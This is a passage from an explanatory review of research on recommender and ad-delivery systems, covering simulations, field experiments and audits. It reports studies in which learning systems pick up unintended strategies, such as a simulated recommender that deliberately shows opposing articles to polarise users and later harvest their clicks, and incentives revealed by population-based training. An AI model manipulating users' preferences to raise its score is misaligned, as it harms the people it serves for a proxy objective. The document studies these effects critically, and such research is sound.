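The reward table shows why. A learner that cooperates with probability c in every round has an average reward of (c − 1) ÷ 2, which is −0.05 if it cooperates 90 percent of the time and −0.45 if it cooperates 10 percent of the time. The update rule within each learner credits an action only with the reward from the same round, which favours defecting. But the ranking compares whole learners, and those that usually cooperate tend to start each round from a better position.

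Larger populations are more likely to contain an exceptionally cooperative learner, and shorter intervals create more chances to copy it. Failures occurred even with intervals of a single round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the ranking also exploits a correlation between rounds, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous one too.

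They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no population and no weight on future rewards.

### Why Q-learning also failed

The Q-learning program chose an action at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise took the one with the higher estimated value. In three of five runs, it cooperated in about 80 to 90 percent of rounds.

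The program could not observe its previous action, so it kept just one estimate for defecting and one for cooperating. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the program would correctly defect. But the program usually repeats its previous action, so most of its defections follow a defection and earn −1/2, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. This can bring the two estimates close together. When the estimate for defecting becomes higher, the program switches to defecting and earns 1/2 once. It then earns −1/2 each round until the estimate drops and it goes back to cooperating.

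This failure depended on an unusual starting point, in which the researchers gave the program one artificial memory of defecting and receiving −1/2, and set its previous action to cooperate. The program always learned to defect without such a start, but 10 of 30 runs with it failed, including the original three. The behaviour persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000. The experiment proves that setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but gives little evidence of how often this would go wrong in practice. Real feeds share the condition that makes the error possible, since they have data on only part of how their earlier recommendations affected a user.

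### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and loyal types arrive more often. A small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click on and puts one type in the top position. The user then clicks according to their interests.

Two fixed rules change the audience after each visit. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article. Its interest in that article's topic always rises by a fixed amount, and the simulation then rescales its interests, which lowers its interest in other topics.

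The researchers trained groups of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, ranking them by how accurately they predicted clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also changed the mix of users faster and their interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders might affect users more simply because they are more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at the same accuracy. Below about 60 percent accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, but above that it caused more. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up the revealed incentive. The pattern held under different settings as long as the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than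 their interests.

### Context swapping

A learner benefits from changing its environment only if it stays there long enough to collect the reward. Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every round. A learner that cooperates then improves the score of the next learner to arrive and lowers its own ranking.

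In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one round, where cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time. In the Q-learning experiment, no run with context swapping ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

Rotating recommenders among copies of the simulated news site did not noticeably reduce the changes in users under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The method works best when the copies are interchangeable, but each audience changes in response to its recommender, so the audiences come to need different recommendations. A platform that rotated recommenders among real users would probably have the same problem, because personalisation depends on users being different.

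### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that counts future rewards. They call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. Using a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which, they argue that the incentive to do this can arise in most current designs for reinforcement learning recommenders. A particular system may not act on that incentive. Under their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same learning process would not have produced if recommendations did not change users' preferences.

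Their simulated recommender shows each user 30 political articles in turn, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
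| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on. Each click earns one point, and the discount factor of 0.999 means that late clicks count almost as much as early ones. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the chance at 75 percent. The centrist user's chances of clicking stay the same throughout.

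Q-learning found a strategy with three phases. For a left-wing user, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, even though the user seldom clicked on them. It then showed mostly left-wing articles for the second half, when the user was more likely to click on them than at the start. For right-wing users it did the same with the sides reversed, while its recommendations for centrist users closely matched their initial preferences. The recommender also used the strategy on user profiles that were not part of its training, and retraining it several times produced much the same policy.

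The second phase is the main evidence of tampering. By then the recommender has identified the user's side, and an opposing article has only about a 10 percent chance of a click. Showing one makes sense only because of its effect on later clicks.

### How large was the gain?

Kasirzadeh and Evans plot the rewards without giving totals, and the plots show little benefit from tampering. A crude alternative earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with whichever source had the highest average. They find this worrying because the algorithm kept converging on tampering even though a safer policy would have earned nearly as much.

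The comparison is imperfect because about three of the crude policy's ten random articles come from the opposing side, so that policy also polarises users a little by accident. A stricter comparison would use the paper's own definition and train the same algorithm with the polarisation effect switched off.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the strength of that effect. If the recommender knew from the start that it had the strong left user, and if nothing changed that user, 30 left-wing articles would bring an average of 12 clicks. Suppose it instead shows 7 left-wing articles, 8 right-wing ones and then 15 left-wing ones. With q as the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles at the end:

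Expected clicks: 7 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1 + 15 × q = 3.6 + 15q

At the cap of 75 percent, this comes to about 14.9 clicks, a gain of 24 percent. But the plan breaks even only if q reaches 56 percent, which requires each opposing article to raise the chance of a click by more than 4 percent of its current value. With a weaker effect, the recommender would get more clicks by just showing left-wing articles.

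Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the neural network version common in industry might have settled on a safe policy and missed a better one. Their result therefore shows that tampering is the best strategy in this small simulation, but a commercial system has far more possible recommendations and much noisier data, and might never find it.

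*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) builds on an earlier version of this work. Its simulation includes users who leave the platform, and it rewards some recommenders for polarising or depolarising users. The designer asked for this manipulation, so it isn't an unexpected strategy. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that current systems are capable of it.

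### Users can change without any strategy

Both main studies assume that recommendations change people. On the simulated news site, every article in the top position raises users' interest in its topic, and Krueger and colleagues say that the environment produces auto-induced distributional shift "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that opposing views polarise people, basing this on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, and they call their version greatly simplified. These simulations can show whether an algorithm exploits an influence over users, but not how strong that influence is on real users.

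In other models, a feed changes its users without any algorithm learning to exploit them. De Pasquale and colleagues consider users with opinions between 0 and 1 and a feed that always shows content matching a user's current opinion. Users who start above 0.5 move towards 1, and those who start below it move towards 0. The feed does not plan ahead, and it would do just as well if users' opinions stayed the same.

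Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, calculated how fast such changes can happen. In their model, people's preferences move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. A person's affinity for an item runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose that a feed shows the same item every time and that each showing has less effect than the one before. For one such rate of decline, the affinity a after t showings is given by:

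1 ÷ a_t² = 1 + (1 ÷ a_0² − 1) ÷ (t + 1)²

Starting from a mild affinity of 0.2, nine showings raise it to 0.90:

1 ÷ a_9² = 1 + (25 − 1) ÷ 100 = 1.24

An item the user mildly dislikes pushes them just as quickly towards −1. In this model, the feed can therefore get excellent ratings without learning much about the user, by finding anything they slightly like and repeating it.

*Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) raises the same doubt about modern recommenders, whose reported gains might come from understanding users better or from exploiting their weaknesses to make them consume too much. For example, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one component of YouTube's reinforcement learning recommender raised watch time by 0.85 percent, but YouTube's researchers did not determine whether any of the gain came from recommendations changing users' later preferences.

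The definition used by Kasirzadeh and Evans can be applied in a simulation to tell a learned strategy from a side effect. If the system makes the same recommendations after training in a world where users can't change, it was not exploiting its influence on them. By that test, the feed described by De Pasquale and colleagues has no tampering strategy, although it drives its users to extremes. Fixing such a feed would take a different rule for choosing content, or a penalty on preference change. Hiding or removing an incentive to change people would not fix it.

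### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

In earlier models, users keep consuming whatever the feed offers. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models users who know that content influences them and cut back in response. It shows mathematically that cutting back can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in opinion while users still get some benefit from the platform, although this requires them to notice the influence.

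In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) instead change the recommender, training one module to maximise engagement and another to discourage excessively long sessions. Compared with a recommender trained only for engagement, this reduced addiction-like behaviour in simulated users without lowering engagement. The simulated users follow a model from computational neuroscience that allows for differences in impulsivity, so the result depends on how accurate that model is. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) note more generally that such simulations rely on assumptions about how recommendations influence behaviour.

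Another simulation suggests an explanation for extreme content that differs from Russell's. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) separately varies how much a ranking system personalises results and how much it rewards engagement. Personalisation had the strongest effect on polarisation, while rewarding engagement made extreme content more visible. In this model, users with extreme views matter because they are more active, not because they are more predictable. Their activity pushes extreme content up the ranking, where more moderate users see it and begin to interact with it too, and this can happen even if the ranking system cannot learn how people change.

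Researchers have also begun to replace hand-written user models with language models. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates networks of 100 language-model users over 200 time steps. All four recommendation methods produced more polarisation than a baseline in which users interacted only with their neighbours, with average increases of 0.05 to 0.12 on the study's scale. But users with recommendations also saw more content at each step, and the differences shrank when the researchers matched the amount. Part of the effect may therefore come from how much content users see rather than from what the algorithm selects.

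Language models can be poor at simulating how people respond to influence. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared how sycophantic real users, simulated users and chatbots were in conversation. With real users, sycophancy from either side was followed by more sycophancy from the other. Simulated users were highly sycophantic almost from the start, and when they became more so, the chatbot became less sycophantic in its next reply. Chatbot conversations differ from news feeds, but a similar error in a news feed simulation could make a self-reinforcing loop look self-correcting.

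## What deployed recommenders have been shown to do

Experiments on real users don't depend on assumptions about how people respond to a feed. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to get people to stop using the app at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly clips reminding viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform ran the campaign on a random group of users, who then used the app more at night than everyone else. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) argues that the recommender had learned from the campaign.

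### The sleep reminder experiment

A typical user of the platform gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. Its recommender ranks videos by a weighted formula like X's, in which predicted viewing time counts towards the score. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a constant to the scores of the reminder clips for 10 percent of its users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed, so it could place at most one clip among the roughly 3,200 videos a typical user received over the eight days.

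Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Across the whole treatment group, including users who received no reminder, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher than in the control group and total use was 2.18 percent higher.

The estimated rise in late-night use is 93 percent for people who got a reminder because of the bonus. That figure is probably inflated, because it divides the increase by an average that includes people who never open the app at night. They make up about a third of the sample, and the bonus could not reach them.

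Two checks support the basic result. Among users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, the treated and control groups behaved alike. The groups also spent the same amount of time on live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control.

The effect outlasted the campaign. The table shows how much more the treated group used the app. It is based on weekly data, which give slightly different figures for the campaign period.

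| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 3 weeks later | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| 5 weeks later | +4.4% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No significant difference |

The evidence for a lasting rise is strong in every week for late-night use but much weaker for total use, where the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level in three of the first six weeks after the campaign.

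### How a reminder could become training data

Luo and colleagues propose that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected few reactions that could have corrected the estimate. The bonus acted as forced exploration by showing people clips that would normally have ranked too low, and their reactions became new training data.

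Luo and colleagues model a user's taste for a category as a number θ between 0 and 1, and the recommender's estimate of it as m. The estimate also sets how much of the category the feed shows. New data would move the estimate by ω × (θ − m), where ω, the weight on the new data, is larger when the data are more informative. Because changing a recommendation policy has costs, the platform keeps the old one unless the estimate would move by more than a threshold. They call the range below this threshold an inaction zone.

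Take a user with a true taste of 0.6, an estimate of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.1 (all invented):

Routine data, ω = 0.1: 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.04, so nothing changes

Campaign data, ω = 0.5: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.20, so the estimate rises to 0.4

In the model, 1 − (θ − m)² measures how well the feed suits the user. This value rises from 0.84 to 0.96 and stays there after the bonus ends, and the user watches more, although their taste has not changed.

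### Did the recommender really change?

Luo and colleagues could see what the platform recommended but not the recommender's internal estimates, so they inferred the update from changes in people's feeds. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations in the treated group was 3.9 percent larger for games and 2.5 percent larger for anime than in the control group. It was 2.4 percent smaller for books and 1.8 percent smaller for cars. These are relative changes, so games went from about 3.9 to 4.1 percent of the feed. Across 38 categories, those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the experiment gained the most.

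There are simpler explanations. The clips may have persuaded people that late-night viewing was fun, or people may have enjoyed the novelty. Luo and colleagues reply that such effects should fade quickly and shouldn't rearrange the rest of the feed. They take more seriously the possibility that the clips worked as adverts for celebrity content. To test it, they split viewing into two parts:

Videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the user watches

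The second part rose in almost every category, with no significant relation to how close the category was to celebrity content. This suggests that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within categories. If the clips had worked as adverts, the rise should have been largest in the closest categories. Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the clips made people fonder of the app in general, but the lack of any effect on live streams counts against this.

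Some of the results fit their account badly. The campaign had supposedly revealed the appeal of celebrity entertainment, but that category gained only 0.6 percent in the later weeks, far less than games. Music and dance lost share, even though several of the celebrities were singers. Under their account, the feed should also change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

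A more basic difficulty is that recommendations change whenever users' behavior does. If the clips had changed what people wanted, or had kept them awake, their recommendations would have changed too. Time of day is one of the inputs to the score, so more late-night viewing might bring more games and anime even if the recommender had not corrected a mistaken estimate. A better experiment would show the reminder to two random groups and leave one group's reactions out of the training data. If the effect lasted only in the group whose reactions were included, learning by the recommender would be the cause.

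The measured effect may also be too small, because the recommender pools data across users and the control group's feeds may have shifted in the same direction. The reminder may have worked as intended for a few people. Among users who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2 percent lower in the treated group than in the control group, though the difference was only marginally significant.

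### An unexpected strategy, or ordinary learning?

If Luo and colleagues are right, the case meets part of the definition of an unexpected strategy. The recommender learned a new pattern of recommendations that raised its score, and nobody at the platform had foreseen that a campaign for sleep would produce it. But the case is better described as ordinary learning that defeated an intervention. The recommender used its usual method of predicting what each person will watch and showing more of it. Its score did not include sleep, so an extra hour of viewing at 3 a.m. counted as a success. People also chose the bonus that started the process.

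In Luo and colleagues' model, the user's taste never changes, and the recommender's suggestions only get closer to it. This differs from the user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans found in simulation, where a recommender gave up clicks to change what a user would click on later.

Time spent watching indicates a good match only if people want what they watch. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide rationally whether to start watching but impulsively how long to continue, and an algorithm that infers their interest from the time they spend. In this model, users who plan far enough ahead can steer the algorithm by refusing tempting content, while the others serve its objective. A low-effort way to signal disinterest, such as an extra click, makes steering considerably easier. Someone who keeps scrolling at 3 a.m. and regrets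 it the next morning fits this model well, but a platform that measures interest by time spent would count that person as satisfied.

### Do feeds change political views?

Most of the good field evidence on whether recommenders change people, rather than just hold their attention, concerns politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested three changes to Facebook and Instagram users' feeds: chronological order, fewer reshared posts, and fewer posts from like-minded sources. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, reports that showing fewer reshares or fewer like-minded sources did not reduce polarisation. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

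*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides a reason not to conclude that feeds are politically harmless. The Meta experiment on chronological order switched an algorithm off for people already using it. In summer 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before, so they could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

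Switching users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Users who were switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithmic feed off had no comparable effect. A small sample can't explain this, because three times as many participants started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

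The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm showed more posts by political activists, and people who had been switched to it started following more conservative activists. When researchers looked at what these people would see in chronological order, conservative accounts supplied 60 percent more of the posts than they did for people who had never switched. As with the sleep reminders, a temporary change in recommendations had a lasting effect, in this case on which accounts people followed. The users who had originally chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

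X's algorithm may have promoted activists simply because their posts were popular, since posts in the algorithmic feed had far more likes and comments than posts in the chronological one. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause was popularity or a deliberate choice by the company, nor does it show that the algorithm learned to make people more conservative.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). A language model flagged political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

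The engagement results bear on Russell's argument that feeds benefit from polarising their users. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, and the flagged posts got no more engagement than other political posts. A recommender scored on engagement would have gained little by making people more hostile, at least within a week. But the small differences in reposts and likes all favoured hostile content, so a modest gain remains possible.

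A longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking, for example, moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from credible outlets. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or attitudes to political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

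With less polarising feeds, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform making the same changes would reduce polarisation more.

### YouTube, music and books

Results from YouTube give little support to the idea that recommendations quickly radicalise viewers. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", and found limited effects on people's opinions (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). But participants used a custom-built site and watched for an average of 23 minutes (University of Pennsylvania, *Naturalistic experiments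 on YouTube*), which is too short to detect a change that builds up over months.

An audit can examine the real recommender, but it usually records what the system shows and not how viewers respond. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes an audit of YouTube Shorts in which researchers classified 685,842 videos. Recommendations tended to move from political videos towards ordinary entertainment. This is consistent with a system that selects whatever holds the most viewers, and hard to reconcile with one that pushes people to political extremes.

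Fewer field experiments have studied users' tastes. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week study in which Spotify users who were nudged to explore did so less and less, though some change in their listening profiles remained. In another study, when a book app recommended genres that its customers didn't normally choose, they picked a wider range of books but spent less time on the app.

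None of these field studies has shown that a recommender learned to change people's preferences because doing so raised its score. Most of them randomise what people see, which can show that a feed affects its users but not why the recommender chose its contents. Testing for the reason would require two recommenders that differ only in whether their score counts a user's later engagement. If the one scored on later engagement got fewer clicks at first, but regained them because its recommendations had changed what people chose, it would have learned to change its users. Outside researchers can't run that experiment without a platform's help.

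### Scores that cover a longer period

Some production recommenders are now trained with rewards for later engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a Pinterest system that rewards early signs of return visits. The system runs in the site's home feed, search results, related images and notifications.

Pinterest's engineers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behaviour that predicted a lasting return, defined as at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 percent of these people returned. Those who saved images or followed one image to related ones were more likely to return. Those who skimmed many topics were less likely to, after the engineers adjusted for how much each person had seen.

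One of the resulting rewards gives a recommendation credit for what the user does in the rest of the session:

Reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the user's next action, r₂ is the value of the action after that, and so on, and γ is a discount factor. Saves, downloads and screenshots have positive values. In a live experiment, a version based on downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 percent.

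Even these signals can mislead. Another version penalised images that people opened and left within a second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but over a longer period less active users used the site less. The engineers reduced the limit to half a second for those users, and in another experiment, which lasted a month, the trends were positive for everyone.

A third reward comes closest to deliberately changing people's tastes. It doubles the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with an image unlike any of their established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged in at least two kinds of use rose by 0.18 percent, and saves in the home feed rose by 0.42 percent. Unlike the book app, Pinterest gained engagement by broadening what people chose, perhaps because the reward counted a new interest only if the person had responded to it. The engineers intended this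 behaviour, and it may uncover interests people already had rather than changing their tastes.

Pinterest's models use supervised learning and don't plan a series of recommendations, but rewarding them for later saves also rewards saves that happen because an earlier image changed what the user wanted. How engineers choose between models may matter as much. They compare versions over three to four weeks, and if each user stays with one version, they will tend to choose a version that makes its users easier to engage, even if its training counted only immediate clicks. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training revealed a hidden incentive through the same kind of selection. Pinterest's published results give no sign that this has happened, but sessions, saves and return visits would rise in much the same way whether the recommendations had improved or the users had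 changed.

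## Choosing who sees an advert and what to bid

A news feed starts with a person and picks posts for them. Ad delivery starts with a message. The advertiser describes who may see it, and the platform picks which of those people do. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, set out the steps on Facebook. The advertiser chooses an outcome, such as views, clicks or sales, and sets a budget, and Facebook then bids on the advertiser's behalf. Whenever Facebook has a free slot to show someone an advert, it runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. The advert with the highest total value wins, according to a formula that Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) give in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

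Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a particular person will do what the advertiser wants. After showing the advert, the platform records what the person did and uses these records to help choose who sees later adverts. If women rarely see an advert, the platform collects little data on how women would respond to it. The same exposure bias affects feeds.

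This can skew an advert's audience. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employer bids $1 per click, the quality score is zero, and the platform predicts that 2 percent of men and 1.5 percent of women will click. Showing the advert to a man is then worth 2 cents, and showing it to a woman is worth 1.5 cents. If the best rival advert is worth 1.7 cents for everyone, the employer wins every auction for a man and none for a woman.

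Rival bids can produce the same result even when predicted click rates are equal. If the predicted click rate is 2 percent for both sexes, but the highest rival bid is worth 1.7 cents for a man and 2.3 cents for a woman, the employer again reaches only men. In both examples, the employer would win every auction by raising its bid to $1.20. Rival bids vary from one real auction to the next, so real skews are less extreme.

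### Job adverts with identical targeting

Ali and colleagues ran adverts for 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. Every advert ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy. Facebook reports the sex of the people an advert reaches but not their race, so the researchers built the audience from North Carolina voter records, which list race. They took white voters from one group of media regions and Black voters from another. Facebook's breakdown by region then showed roughly how many people of each race saw each advert.

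In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job adverts was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, the audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi driver adverts was 75 percent Black. All the adverts competed for the same people at the same time, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. That competition could have skewed all the adverts towards the same group, but it would not explain why the lumber adverts went mostly to men and the cashier adverts mostly to women.

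The results for housing adverts are harder to interpret because they depend on the comparison used. The adverts' audiences ranged from 51 to 72 percent Black. A generic advert that only linked to Google's home page reached an audience that was about 72 percent Black, so by that standard the housing adverts at 51 percent had shifted towards white users. Those same adverts look fair when compared with the target audience, which contained equal numbers of Black and white voters.

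Further experiments traced much of the skew to Facebook's automated analysis of the picture. When the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding advert and a cosmetics advert after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women in each audience reversed within an hour, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly. The researchers also made pictures 98 percent transparent, so people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the image data. Among all US users, adverts with hidden "masculine" pictures reached an audience that was about 58 percent male, compared with 44 percent for hidden "feminine" ones. People couldn't see the difference, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures itself.

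The experiments don't show how the classifier works or whether its predictions were right. Click rates can't easily be used to check the predictions, because the few women who saw a lumber advert were probably the ones Facebook expected to click. For an employer who wanted applicants of both sexes, the skew fits the definition of an unexpected strategy, since it served the goal of more clicks in a way the employer never chose. But Facebook did intend its system to look for people who were likely to click.

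### The price of women's attention

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports a skew with a different cause. An advert for careers in science and technology ran in 191 countries and was meant for both sexes, but over 20 percent more men than women saw it. Women had the higher click rate, as Ali and colleagues note, so a system that optimised only for clicks should have favoured them. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that younger women are a prized audience and cost more to reach, so an algorithm that minimises cost shows the advert to more men.

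Clicks on Facebook cost about 12 cents, and the average price differed between men and women by only a tiny fraction of a cent, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. That difference alone seems too small to explain a 20 percent gap in views, but the average covers only auctions that the advert won. If rivals outbid it for many women, the average leaves out those auctions.

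Evidence from other platforms is mixed. Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) quotes press coverage of a $181 Google campaign that brought about 38,000 views from men and 29,000 from women. On Twitter, a thousand views cost about 60 cents for men and 70 cents for women, which fits the explanation. But women still made up more of the Twitter views, 66,000 against 52,000, so a higher price doesn't always mean a smaller audience.

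Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running identical adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 percent of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45 percent at the highest, as expected if adverts with small budgets lose the more expensive auctions for women. Price and click predictions therefore both affect who sees an advert on Facebook, and they need different remedies. If Facebook made its click predictions identical for men and women, the lumber adverts would reach more women, but the science careers advert could still lose auctions for them.

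### Meta's correction

Meta, Facebook's owner, has since adopted a system that corrects skew in an advert's audience, whatever the cause. In June 2022 it settled a US government lawsuit alleging that its delivery of housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum, and stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts. It built the new system, called the Variance Reduction System, under court oversight that the department said would last until 27 June 2026. Meta voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

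The system compares two proportions for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad views that people in the target audience received on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular advert. If men have an eligible ratio of 50 percent but receive 40 percent of the views:

Variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

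A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. To reduce the variance, a machine learning module raises or lowers the advert's bid for particular viewers. The module receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is most likely to reduce the variance. Meta measures the variance using the sex that users report and an estimate of race based on surname and postcode.

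The settlement requires a variance of at most 10 percent by sex for 91.7 percent of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, and by race for 81 percent of them. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, checks compliance using aggregate figures that Meta supplies every four months. Guidehouse runs no adverts of its own and receives no cost data.

Imana and colleagues tested the system independently by running each advert twice, once declared as a housing advert, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Because Meta may reject undeclared housing adverts, they used adverts for other things, such as golf and a hair product. They used 18 pairs to measure variance by race and 18 to measure it by sex. Variance by race exceeded 10 percent in all 18 adverts run with the system off and fell below 10 percent in all 18 run with it on. Variance by sex was usually below 5 percent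 even with the system off.

The researchers were outsiders and could not see the eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected adverts. This may make the correction look somewhat better than it is. But a system that did nothing would be very unlikely to give adverts for golf and hair products audiences with nearly the same racial mix.

On average, corrected adverts also reached 9.82 percent fewer people, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02 percent. In four of six comparisons using the hair advert, both groups saw it less. The voluntary extension to job and credit adverts seemed to have little effect. When the researchers declared the hair advert as a job or credit advert, its audience was 55 to 60 percent Black, compared with 43 to 44 percent when they declared it as housing and 60 to 65 percent with no correction. That result comes from a single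 advert shown to three audiences.

The compliance target is itself a proxy metric, and a platform could meet it without giving people fairer access to housing. It counts views rather than people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives every advert the same weight. Using data on almost 33,000 political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that if a platform left the largest 19 percent of adverts uncorrected, 79 percent of views would escape correction. They don't show that Meta does this, but recommend that the reviewer check.

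A simpler method did better in their tests. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The four campaigns together generally reached more people in every group than one corrected $20 campaign. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of views. Few advertisers know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to divide the budgets for them. Still, the result suggests that much of the extra cost comes from Meta's particular method.

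### Programs that learn what to bid

Advertisers often use automated bidding tools, and some of these learn. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated two Q-learning programs that bid against each other for an item worth 1 to both. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each kept one estimate of each bid's payoff and had no memory of earlier auctions, unlike the price-setting programs of Calvano and colleagues, which used the previous round's prices.

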